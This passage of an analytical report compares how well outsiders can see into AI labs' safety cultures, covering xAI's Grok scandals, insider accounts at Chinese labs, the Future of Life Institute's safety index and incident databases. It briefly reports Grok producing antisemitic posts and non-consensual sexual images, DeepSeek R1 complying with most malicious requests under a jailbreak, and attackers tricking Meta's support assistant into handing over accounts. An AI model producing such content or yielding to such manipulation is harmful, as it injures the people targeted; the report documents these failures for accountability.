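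Much of what Grok did wrong happened publicly on X, Musk's social network. After Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic posts there in July 2025, members of Congress asked xAI what safety tests it completes before updating the chatbot, and whether any of them covered the risk of promoting violence against Jews (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025). xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts appeared, but did not publish the model card describing how it had tested the model until 20 August, six weeks later.

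Late in 2025 Grok produced a flood of sexualised images of real people, allegedly including children, without their consent. Nolan reports that xAI, after some delay, said it had changed the chatbot to block such images. In January 2026 the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission each opened an investigation of X over the images. In *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026), Lieff Cabraser, the firm representing the plaintiffs, describes a class action on behalf of minors alleging that xAI knowingly designed and profited from the image generator.

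The problem had not gone away by October, when Menin told the second council hearing that she had used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds. According to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026), Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team "could look into that specific instance". Menin is a politician who has proposed legislation on AI, and one image is little evidence of how often the safeguards fail. But other people can repeat her test, unlike a conversation between Kim and Ba.

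This outside evidence supports a firm conclusion even though the insider record is thin. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that xAI neglected its safeguards on images. If the anonymous accounts are three times as likely at a company that did, the odds rise to 3 to 1. If a public failure on this scale is ten times as likely at such a company, they rise further to 30 to 1, or about 97%. The figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. They are not quite, because The Verge's sources spoke after the scandal and may have been influenced by it. Without those sources, the odds are still 10 to 1.

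The images show that the safeguards failed, and the insiders' accounts help to explain why. A careful company might have one such failure by accident, but it is much less likely to have a second scandal within months and former staff who say that safety had little support and that the owner regarded it as censorship. It is reasonable to conclude that xAI took too little care in 2025 to keep Grok from producing hateful and sexual material, whatever a court decides about Kim's dismissal.

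The same reasoning does not extend to everything Kim alleges. His lawyers call his concerns "remarkably prescient" because of the sexual images, but the warnings they describe are mainly about racial bias, bombs and biological weapons. The closest match is his complaint, made in December 2024 after xAI released an image model, that safety had too few resources. His written report on bias came a month after Grok praised Hitler, so it could show that he took the problem seriously but not that he predicted it. Grok's sexual images also aren't evidence of whether it would have given someone useful help with anthrax. Independent tests of the versions Kim worked on could help settle that question, as could xAI's own test results if his lawyers obtain them through discovery.

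### What joining SpaceX changes

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so xAI now raises the same difficulty as Google DeepMind and Meta's AI units. SpaceX has a disputed record on the treatment of staff. Eight former employees sued it for retaliation in 2024, according to their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2024). In 2023, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries at the company, which some workers blamed on a lax safety culture. SpaceX has defended its safety record. Musk runs both businesses, so this history is relevant to how he responds to criticism, but injuries at a rocket factory should not be counted as AI incidents.

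Tangermann suggests that going public may bring more scrutiny. It should bring some, because US law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, describe their main risks and report important lawsuits. But these rules exist to protect investors, who care about losses large enough to affect the share price. A company generally need not report a claim for damages worth less than 10% of its current assets, which are roughly its cash and what it expects to turn into cash within a year. One engineer's claim for lost pay and equity would almost certainly fall far below that threshold at SpaceX. Joining a larger company also raises the threshold, so xAI could have more disputes like Kim's without having to report any of them.

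Employees gain some protection, because federal law forbids listed companies and their subsidiaries to retaliate against staff who report suspected fraud on shareholders. This might cover an engineer who reported that the company had lied to investors about Grok's safety tests, but one who reported only that the tests were poor would probably have to rely on other laws, such as the California laws Kim is using. Shareholders can also sue a company that misleads them about its safeguards. If such a suit survived a motion to dismiss, discovery could produce internal records that no employee had been willing to leak.

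## Chinese AI labs: wide coverage abroad, almost no insider accounts

DeepSeek featured in nearly a fifth of the AI coverage that CARMA counted for 2025, but no DeepSeek employee appears to have publicly described a dispute over safety there. This is partly because of language, as staff at Chinese labs do talk to Chinese reporters, but little of what they say reaches English readers. They mostly discuss reorganisations, rivalries and shortages of computing power, though, and accounts of safety disputes are very rare in Chinese too.

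### What Chinese reporters learn from staff

The Chinese business outlets LatePost, 36Kr and Caixin often rely on unnamed employees of technology companies. Most English readers see only the stories that someone chooses to translate, and the English versions can contain mistakes. An AI-generated English digest attached to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) dates one engineer's March 2026 resignation to March 2025 in one place and March 2024 in another.

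What outsiders know about daily life at DeepSeek comes largely from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates an interview he gave to the Chinese press, and KrASIA quotes his description of a team of recent graduates and doctoral interns. In 2026 Tencent Technology obtained a leaked transcript of a nearly four-hour discussion between Liang and his staff, but this too was his own favourable description of the company. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s founder says his workers have no KPIs and no overtime* reports that he said nobody manages the researchers.

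Liang also said that DeepSeek does not really have an organisation and has never written down its vision (Fortune, 2026). If the company is equally informal about safety, a worried engineer has no written rule to cite. labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4* names four researchers who left in 2025 and early 2026, along with the jobs they took or were likely to take. None is known for criticising DeepSeek's safety work.

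A leak at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was more relevant to safety. In October 2024, messages in Chinese chat groups claimed that an intern had sabotaged the training of the company's AI models. ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with a research team's training work and said it had dismissed him that August, but it said the rumours exaggerated the damage. It later sued him for 8 million yuan. ByteDance had said nothing publicly for about two months after the dismissal, so outsiders might never have learned of this security failure without the leak.

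Reporting on Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and on Z.ai has focused on products, funding and share listings. Moonshot's best-known dispute, in late 2024, was between its founder and investors in his previous company. No employee of either lab seems to have publicly described a dispute over safety.

### The departure of Qwen's technical lead

At 12:11 a.m. on 4 March 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, announced on X that he was stepping down. About thirteen hours later, Alibaba's chief executive and other senior managers held an emergency meeting with the team, and 36Kr published details of the meeting the same day. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* translates that report and an earlier one by LatePost.

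The two outlets' unnamed sources described a dispute over how to organise the team. Lin wanted the people who handle different stages of training to work more closely together, but Alibaba planned to divide them into separate units and reduce the part he managed. Some executives had also called Qwen-3.5, the team's latest major model, a "half-finished product". *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) quotes another unnamed source, who blamed Alibaba's practice of setting rival teams to work on the same project.

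At the meeting, staff asked why outside customers could easily buy computing power from Alibaba when its own researchers did not have enough. The company's head of personnel conceded that management had communicated the changes poorly, Cheng reports in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. One team member wrote that "Qwen is nothing without its people", adapting a line OpenAI's staff used during the 2023 board crisis.

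Nobody in these reports complained about safety. Alibaba's staff described an embarrassing quarrel to reporters within hours, so news of a large reorganisation there must be fairly likely to get out, but news of a safety dispute could still be very unlikely to. Business reporters write largely for investors and competitors, who want to know whether the next Qwen model will be late, so the reporters may never ask whether anyone skipped a test. The core team also has only slightly more than 100 people, so managers could probably identify a source who described a particular test. Alternatively, there may have been no safety dispute to report.

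### The anonymous account from Huawei's Pangu team

The closest Chinese equivalent to the whistleblowing at Western labs comes from Huawei, a telecoms and chip company that is not among the eight labs compared here. It is about copying rather than dangerous models, but it includes an allegation about how managers treated an internal complaint.

On 4 July 2025 someone using the name HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub about Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measured how widely certain internal values vary in each layer of the model and compared the pattern with that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The correlation was 0.927, while unrelated models usually score between about 0.3 and 0.7 by HonestAGI's own figures. HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had apparently built its model from Alibaba's.

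Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day. It said it had developed the model independently and had not built it by further training another company's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). HonestAGI had also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice left in Huawei's code. Huawei replied that it followed open-source licences and marked borrowed code as they require. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (Zhang, 2025) adds that some Chinese commenters considered HonestAGI's measure too crude to establish copying.

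Within two days a self-described member of the Pangu team published a long anonymous post, *盘古之殇* (roughly "the tragedy of Pangu", 2025). The author alleged that a neighbouring lab at Huawei had repeatedly presented other companies' models as its own work. In one case, the author said, the lab had enlarged Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B and passed it off as an upgrade of Huawei's 135-billion-parameter model, without removing the name "Qwen" from the code. The author made a similar allegation about a later model and DeepSeek-V3.

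The author had heard second-hand that members of the team wanted to report this to Huawei's business-conduct office but that managers stopped them. The post cites no internal records because the author feared being traced by Huawei's information security staff. The author also worried about retaliation against their family and promised to post every day to show that they were safe. A colleague who had resigned earlier had refused to write an exposé, partly because it might make life worse for those who stayed.

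The post names lab heads and describes work trips down to the afternoon snacks, so the author probably worked at Huawei, but these details don't establish that anyone copied a model. The author had read HonestAGI's paper and conceded that its analysis might not be strong enough, so the two sources are not fully independent on Pangu Pro MoE. The claims about the other models were new, and outsiders could test them on any version whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) Huawei has released. Confirming the allegation about the blocked complaint would require a second witness or a document. Huawei did not address that allegation in its denial, which was a response to HonestAGI.

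According to Bin Adil and Aamir's *modelDNA* (2026), HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, and no neutral party could rerun it during the dispute. Digitimes' *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit*, which misdates the controversy to 2024, reports that Huawei reorganised the Pangu team later in 2025 and that its new head, Richard Yu, admitted in 2026 that the model had not performed well enough. This was not an admission of copying. An English digest, ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), calls the author a former employee, but the author was still at Huawei and only planning to resign.

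The AI Whistleblower Initiative's list of anonymous disclosures covers July 2025 but does not include this one. Its compilers may have considered plagiarism outside their subject, or they may have missed the post because it was in Chinese. A researcher who used the list to count Chinese insider accounts would find none.

### How Alibaba treated an employee who complained

In August 2021 an Alibaba employee posted on the company's internal network that her manager had sexually assaulted her on a business trip and that a client had molested her. She said managers had failed to act when she reported it. Two senior executives resigned. Alibaba dismissed the manager, and it also dismissed ten employees for spreading her account outside the company. Prosecutors later dropped the case against the manager, and a court jailed the client for 18 months.

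That November, Alibaba dismissed the woman herself. She showed a Chinese newspaper, Dahe Daily, the dismissal letter, in which the company accused her of spreading falsehoods that had damaged its reputation.

The Alibaba case had nothing to do with AI safety and predates the Qwen models. It is still relevant to retaliation because the complainant and the ten colleagues who circulated her account all lost their jobs. A Qwen engineer could reasonably conclude that Alibaba punishes staff who make an internal complaint public. But this is one case, and it is much weaker evidence about how the company handles a technical objection raised quietly.

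### Legal and press constraints

Chinese AI labs, like Western employers, use confidentiality agreements and noncompetes. Alibaba, for example, took a former head of its large models to arbitration over a noncompete after he joined ByteDance, according to an AI-generated digest from Caixin Global (2026). Chinese law adds more serious risks, especially for people who speak to foreign reporters.

| Chinese rule | What it could mean for a source at an AI lab |
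|---|---|
| Labour Contract Law | Employers can impose noncompetes of up to two years on senior and technical staff, if they pay compensation |
| Criminal Law, as amended in 2020 | Up to ten years in prison for serious trade-secret offences, and a separate offence of giving trade secrets to foreign organisations |
| Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023 | Protection extends beyond state secrets to other documents and data related to national security and interests |
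| State Secrets Law, revised in 2024 | Staff with access to state secrets need approval to travel abroad |
| Work Safety Law | Employers may not dismiss staff or cut their pay for reporting problems with workplace safety |

The Work Safety Law is the only rule in the table that protects a person who complains, and legislators wrote it with mines and factories in mind. A court might not apply it to a complaint about an untested language model. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for systems to reward and strictly protect whistleblowers who report serious violations to the authorities, but China has no general whistleblower law. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let users report unlawful services to regulators but give lab staff no special protection. The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

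Travel limits make it harder for insiders to speak from abroad. In 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had surrendered their passports. dev.ua relays a report that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, took them to protect information that might count as commercial or even state secrets. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* leaves open whether the company or the state imposed the restriction.

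Bloomberg reported in 2026 that some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel. According to Information Age, officials decided who needed approval based on the importance of people's work as well as their seniority. Neither company commented. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, although Newtalk said this was not a blanket ban.

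Since 15 September 2026 the government has also been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules and endanger China's "industrial or technological security". A political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) warned that officials can define such offences vaguely. The stated aim is to keep technology in China, and officials are not known to have used these rules against a safety critic. But engineers whose families need permission to go on holiday have an obvious reason to avoid displeasing the authorities.

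Chinese rules reserve original reporting on politics and public affairs for licensed outlets, and in 2021 the internet regulator removed Caixin from the list of outlets whose news other sites may republish. The press has more freedom to cover business, as the reporting on Qwen shows. A Chinese forum still carried the full text of the Pangu post in January 2026, with asterisks in place of a few words. One of those words appears to be "rifles", in an old revolutionary slogan, so an automatic filter probably removed them.

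Foreign outlets have fewer staff in China. The country expelled at least 18 foreign correspondents in the first half of 2020, and it allows its citizens to work for foreign media only as assistants, not as reporters. Foreign reporters can still find sources. Bloomberg and The Information both got the travel stories from unnamed people, though these may have been officials or investors rather than lab staff.

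### What outsiders can learn by other means

Z.ai and its competitor MiniMax had to publish prospectuses before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai's prospectus reports revenue of about 312 million yuan for 2024 and a loss of nearly 3 billion yuan. Such figures help outsiders judge how much pressure a lab is under to release products quickly, but not whether anyone inside objected to a release.

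Technical reports can contain safety results. Before its paper on the R1 model appeared in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek added information about safety in response to reviewers' comments. It acknowledged in the paper that R1 was vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek chose the tests, though the reviewers could ask for more.

Chinese regulators probably know more than the public does. A company must file a safety assessment before launching a chatbot for the general public. A 2024 technical standard told companies to test their models on at least 1,000 questions and ensure that the models refused at least 95% of those they should not answer. The government publishes lists of approved services but not their test results. Occasionally, the government or the press reveals an investigation. According to Internetua, Gizmodo reported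 in September 2026 that the internet regulator was checking DeepSeek and Moonshot over suspected transfers of user requests involving Anthropic's Claude.

Tests of open-weight models provide the best evidence, because anyone with enough computing power can download the models and repeat the tests. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common jailbreak on a version of DeepSeek's R1. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. The agency has an interest in promoting American AI, but others can check its result. Outsiders can test for political restrictions in the same way. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 avoided questions about Xi Jinping and the events of 4 June 1989, though it readily assessed Donald Trump (HRIC, 2026).

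Weights can also help settle disputes about copying. A tool Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026 compares samples of two models' weights and can run on a laptop. In their benchmark, it correctly identified the parent of all 13 derived models and falsely matched none of the 107 unrelated pairs. It can't detect distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, because distillation doesn't copy weights.

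In October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Access through websites and apps would remain unrestricted, but transferring a model or running it on servers abroad would come under closer oversight, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered to release models openly and license them overseas. If regulators later refuse such registrations, outsiders will lose access to open releases, their most reliable way of checking Chinese models without help from insiders.

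### Whether Western norms are a fair yardstick

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index acknowledged that it scored companies on norms, such as self-governance and sharing information, that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that Chinese labs have less need to govern themselves because the state already regulates them. On this view, an engineer in Hangzhou who takes a concern to a manager or regulator may be as conscientious as one in San Francisco who posts it on X. The Pangu post supports part of this argument. Its author describes long farewell posts on Huawei's internal forum as a custom, so Huawei's staff criticise the company, but usually in front of colleagues.

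The opposing argument is that if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the harm will be the same whether or not its developer's culture encourages public criticism, and that once a lab has released the weights, people can use the model in any country. State regulation only partly addresses this danger. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks, mainly illegal or politically unacceptable content, discrimination, commercial violations, breaches of personal rights and unreliable answers. A model could pass those tests and still give dangerous scientific help. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 edition, reviewers called it "complete passivity" to leave the gravest risks entirely to government guidance.

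Some Chinese labs have made their own commitments on safety and transparency, so asking whether they have kept them does not impose foreign standards. Z.ai signed an international set of safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, made domestic pledges to test their models for risks and be more transparent about safety.

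The cultural argument is therefore a good reason not to mark a Chinese lab down for having staff who don't criticise it in public. But it doesn't excuse a lab for publishing no tests of dangerous abilities, since a company can publish those without any employee speaking out.

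## Safety grades and incident counts: two published comparisons examined

Most people comparing AI labs will look up a grade or an incident count rather than read court testimony about OpenAI or forum posts about Huawei. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and one of the largest incident counts comes from a 2026 study of three public databases. The coverage gap distorts both, but in different directions. Labs tend to lose marks in the index for disclosing little, while incident counts tend to make a lab look worse when many people use its products and many reporters write about them.

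### How the index grades labs

The Future of Life Institute published its fourth index in July 2026, using evidence it collected until 3 June on the eight labs compared here and Mistral, a French developer. Its staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, from tests of dangerous abilities to corporate governance. Most of the evidence came from the companies' own documents, and the rest from press reports, outside tests and a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey, but xAI, which had answered the previous one, did not.

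Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains closest to their own field, and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta followed with 1.32, and no other company reached 1.

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's overall score fell by only 0.03 between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, but on the scorecard its grade dropped from C+ to C. (Elsewhere in the same report, the institute still calls 2.28 a C+.)

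The grades also go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute says on its website that the index does not cover events after 3 June. Devin Kim sued xAI only six days later, and the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came after that.

### Few leaks as good practice

One of the four indicators in the governance domain concerns reporting culture, and it comes closer than any other to measuring safety culture. For this indicator, the institute looks for:

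- documented whistleblowing cases
- confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements
- leaders' reactions to dissent
- outside evidence on whether staff feel safe to speak
- leaks of safety information
- departures linked to safety

The institute also describes a good company as one that has had no credible retaliation case for two years and where at least 70% of staff say in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The description ends with "Little public leaks as issues are addressed internally."

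Outsiders can't check the explanation that phrase assumes, since a lab whose staff are afraid to talk will also have few leaks. An anonymous staff survey would help to show whether fear is the reason, but none of the nine companies' entries cites one.

The Future of Life Institute found "No public or media record" of whistleblowing, retaliation, disputes over confidentiality agreements or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. This wording is careful because it describes only the record, but the DeepSeek entry overlooks a 2025 report in The Information, citing unnamed people, that some DeepSeek staff had handed over their passports. In the previous edition, the institute had praised DeepSeek's employees for becoming more outspoken about the risks of frontier AI. Their comments, like the estimate of extinction risk by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, concern the technology rather than how an employer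 behaves.

The entries for the better-known labs have gaps too. Anthropic's omits Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team and resigned in February 2026 with a public warning. xAI's contains only the Project Skippy leak, although two former employees had told The Verge in February that the company had little or no safety work. OpenAI's omits Rosie Campbell's testimony in the Musk trial, although the trial ended before the cut-off. The omissions don't all favour the quiet labs, and anyone who used these entries as a list of insider accounts would undercount those about OpenAI as well as xAI.

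Google DeepMind's entry has the opposite problem, because it includes two people from elsewhere in Google alongside the AI engineer who claims that Google dismissed him for protesting against its work for Israel. One was a UK sales employee who had reported a manager's sexual behaviour towards clients, and a tribunal dismissed all her claims. The other was a Google Cloud director who says his supervisor drove him out after he reported the supervisor's misconduct. Neither dispute was about AI. A reviewer who counted cases would have found three at "Google DeepMind", although two of them are not evidence of how the lab treats a worried researcher.

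According to the institute's entry on Meta, Sarah Wynn-Williams's lawyer says that he too is barred from promoting her book. The institute also notes that the US National Labor Relations Board ruled some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegal because they were too broad. The ruling is better evidence about ordinary staff than the order against Wynn-Williams, since it suggests that Meta's restrictions went well beyond one former executive.

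For Alibaba, the institute again cites the 2021 sexual assault case, after which the company dismissed the woman who had complained. A vice-president who had resigned over the scandal later sued her for defamation. This is serious evidence about retaliation, but it is five years old, and the institute recommends in its notes that events from the past two years get twice the weight of older ones.

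### Zero for missing information

The institute treats missing information differently when it scores whistleblowing policies. Its staff rated each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and the right to appeal, and gave zero wherever they had no information.

| Lab | Reporting-culture entry | Policy score | Governance grade, December 2025 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
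|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dropped non-disparagement terms; no recent cases known | 5.7 | B- | B |
| Google DeepMind | Engineer's dismissal claim; two cases from elsewhere in Google; older disputes | 5.6 | C- | C- |
| OpenAI | Exit agreements and resignations; Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal | 5.4 | C+ | C |
| Meta | Wynn-Williams order; illegal clauses | 4.7 | D | D+ |
| xAI | Project Skippy leak | 1.0 | D | F |
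| Alibaba | Retaliation in the 2021 assault case | 0.5 | D+ | D- |
| Mistral | No record | 0.5 | not included | F |
| DeepSeek | No record | 0.0 | D | F |
| Z.ai | No record | 0.0 | D | F |

DeepSeek's silence therefore looks terrible in the policy column but leaves it with a clean record in the column for whistleblower cases. Each rule makes some sense on its own. Giving zero for a missing policy is a fair way to score openness, because a company can publish its policy whenever it likes. An empty case list may only mean that the company has had no whistleblowers, so it would be unfair to give that zero too.

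A zero for openness doesn't measure the quality of any unpublished policy. Z.ai's 0.0 mainly reflects its choice to skip the survey's questions on whistleblowing. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but it scored only 0.5 because it has published so little about them.

The scores at the top of the table are less reliable than they appear. Google has not published a full whistleblowing policy, and much of its 5.6 comes from its own answers to the survey. The institute gave Google 10 out of 10 for protecting staff who go to the media after other channels fail, while OpenAI got 5 and Anthropic 0. In 2025 Google also told the institute that its whistleblowing policy was public and supplied a link to its code of conduct. The institute did not accept the code as sufficient, but it had no comparable way to check Google's other answers.

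Some individual scores also appear to be wrong. OpenAI received zero for letting investigators communicate with anonymous reporters, although its January 2026 policy provides for this. Google received 10 on all four items about AI safety, but only 9 for that part of the policy overall. If OpenAI received full marks on the disputed item and Google received 10 for AI safety, Google would lead with about 5.8, followed by Anthropic with 5.7 and OpenAI with 5.6. These scores are too close to rank the three labs, but the gap between them and DeepSeek's zero does reflect a difference in what the companies have disclosed.

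The expert reviewers disagreed about how to treat DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any whistleblowing or retaliation at these labs. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much each view affected the result.

The institute acknowledges that companies control most of what it sees, so it struggles to tell whether a lab that discloses little is also doing little safety work. It cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also warns that, because it relies on documents, it may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. A high grade is therefore decent evidence that a lab has published serious safety plans, but weak evidence that its managers listen when an engineer says the plan isn't working.

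### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

AIWI, which campaigns for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, also supported the institute's research on those policies. This helps explain why publication counts so heavily in the scores, though it doesn't make them wrong. The institute argues that outsiders and prospective employees can judge a policy only if they can read it, and that an unpublished one may hide restrictive terms.

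Of the nine companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a policy by June 2026. Anthropic updated its policy that February, adding more channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might break its rules for managing dangerous models. xAI described some of its arrangements to the institute in 2025 but has not published the policy.

Meta keeps its main policy internal and summarises it in its code of conduct. It told the institute that it was developing a separate procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Staff would be able to report anonymously, but all reports, including any about the chief AI officer, would eventually reach that officer, the director of alignment and risk, and an internal governance body. Meta scored zero on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

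Publishing a policy arguably matters less than the campaign suggests. California's frontier AI law already requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to people who use it. Illinois has passed similar rules that take effect in 2027. These duties apply whether or not a company publishes its policy, and even when a public policy is well written, a manager can still punish people for using it.

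Still, staff can't easily hold a company to promises they have never seen, and publishing them makes later changes visible. Publishing results would help more. The institute reserves its highest transparency level for companies that disclose how many reports they receive, what the reports concern and what happens next. It notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish annual whistleblowing figures. None of the nine AI companies scored above zero for measuring how well its system works.

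### What the labs said about their contracts

In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their agreements with current or former staff contained clauses that might deter staff from disclosing AI risks. Anthropic said no. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said yes, but explained that the clauses restrict only public disclosure and leave staff free to report internally or to regulators. OpenAI added that it uses non-disparagement terms only where it and the employee have agreed not to criticise each other. xAI answered other questions about whistleblowing but left this one blank, and Z.ai skipped them all. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not return the survey.

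The exception for regulators protects people who want an authority to act, but it matters less for the coverage gap because regulators often keep what they learn confidential, and the public may never hear of it.

Google's answer is especially useful because there are so few insider accounts of safety disputes at DeepMind. About a year before Sofia Liguori spoke of a lifelong ban on criticising Google, the company confirmed that some of its agreements restrict what people may say publicly. The survey doesn't show how many people signed them or how strictly Google enforces them, but the answer is hard to reconcile with the 10 out of 10 that the institute later gave Google for protecting disclosures to the media.

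The 2026 survey is less helpful on this point. Google said that nothing had changed. One company said it uses no such restrictions, but it is unclear which one, because the columns in the printed table seem to be misaligned. A description of Meta's policy appears where Anthropic's answer should be. The company reporting no restrictions is probably Anthropic, which said the same in 2025. It could be Meta, but that would be surprising, since Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Wynn-Williams at the time.

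### The most documented lab did not come last

More coverage does not always make a lab look worse. OpenAI is the subject of more insider accounts than any other lab, and many of them concern what the governance domain covers, yet its C in that domain was the second-best of the nine grades. xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all received an F.

Insider accounts count for little in the index. Reporting culture is one of four indicators in one of six domains, so it would contribute 1/24 of the overall score if every indicator in a domain had equal weight. Raising that mark from the worst possible to the best would then add about 0.18 points (4.3 ÷ 24), while OpenAI trails Anthropic by 0.38. This is a rough estimate because the reviewers could weight the indicators as they wished, but bad publicity about whistleblowers is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two labs.

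Publicity may still have lowered OpenAI's governance grade. The grade fell from C+ to C even though the company had replaced a three-page whistleblowing policy with a much fuller one and the institute recorded no change in its legal structure. The only new item in its reporting-culture entry was the dismissal of Beiermeister, which the institute, in summarising the reviewers' comments, cites as an example of conduct that doesn't match a company's policy. The dismissal therefore seems to have counted against OpenAI, even though Beiermeister and the company disagree about why it happened.

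However, the panel had also changed. Two reviewers had left since December and one had joined, which could easily move an average by a third of a grade.

Withholding information appears to have lowered grades more than new cases did. DeepSeek and Z.ai fell from D to F with no new cases against them, and xAI, which had stopped answering the survey, fell by the same amount. Meta, which returned the survey only for the second of these two editions, rose from D to D+ despite its treatment of Wynn-Williams. Four companies are too few to prove that disclosure improves grades, especially with a partly new panel, but one would expect it to in a system that gives zero for missing information.

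It would therefore be wrong to dismiss OpenAI's C as a product of media attention, or to read DeepSeek's F as a finding that DeepSeek silences its staff. The institute has no evidence either way on whether DeepSeek does this.

### What incident databases count

Incident databases catalogue harm that AI systems have caused, and people often compare companies by their number of entries. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three such databases into a list of 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two-thirds of the list came from the OECD's monitor, which groups news reports.

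Their list is better than a raw count of database entries. They merged duplicates and treated a harmful event and any later lawsuits about it as one incident, which avoids much of the repeated counting that affects stories about OpenAI. They also checked whether the OECD's entries described actual harm. An entry that records a warning, such as the one on Coxon's resignation, should fail that test.

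Two versions of Anthropic's Claude did most of the classification, including attributing incidents to companies. Anthropic is one of the companies in the data, which is a conflict of interest, though probably a minor one. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) except Google's parent, Alphabet. Among companies not registered with the SEC, OpenAI was followed by TikTok, Anthropic and X. xAI is not on that list, but its chatbot Grok posts on X, so some of Grok's incidents may have been attributed to X.

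This ranking is weak evidence of safety culture. About 43% of the incidents involve malicious use, such as making a fake video to run a scam. Better safeguards can prevent some of this, but criminals also choose tools that are popular and easy to use. Alphabet's total also covers far more than its AI lab. In one incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Those changes may well have been harmful, but they are no evidence of whether DeepMind's managers respect its safety researchers.

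Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies. By CARMA's count, OpenAI received about ten times as much press coverage as DeepSeek in the first half of 2026. If both companies' chatbots gave someone the same dangerous medical advice, a journalist would be more likely to write about ChatGPT, and a database could then pick up the article. DeepSeek's absence from the top of the list is therefore weak evidence that its models are safer. Its R1 model did poorly in the US government's jailbreak test, which suggests they are less safe.

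### How rarely companies report incidents to investors

Companies listed in the United States have to describe their main risks to investors, but their filings rarely report individual incidents, so they fill few of the gaps in press coverage. For 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues could compare what a company responsible for the incident told the SEC before and after it. The company reported the incident itself in only 33 of these cases, or 1.7%.

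The 1.7% applies only to the 1,901 matched incidents, out of 9,001 in total. It counts reports in SEC filings but not blog posts or safety reports, where Anthropic and OpenAI have described some of their own failures. Neither company had SEC filings that the researchers could match, so the figure is a finding about companies such as Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla.

In half of the matched incidents, the company had not named even the general type of risk in its earlier filings and did not do so in its next regular report. Disclosure has improved quickly, as this share fell from 68% for incidents in 2022 to 26% for those in the first half of 2026. But the researchers found that companies tended to add AI risks at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, and seldom because of an incident of their own.

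On 17 April 2026, for example, hackers began tricking Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's next quarterly report, on 30 April, expanded its warnings about AI agents but didn't mention the attacks. Meta may not have known about them yet, since they had begun only 13 days earlier. Even if it had known, it might have had no duty to mention them, because an incident at a company of Meta's size can harm users without mattering to investors.

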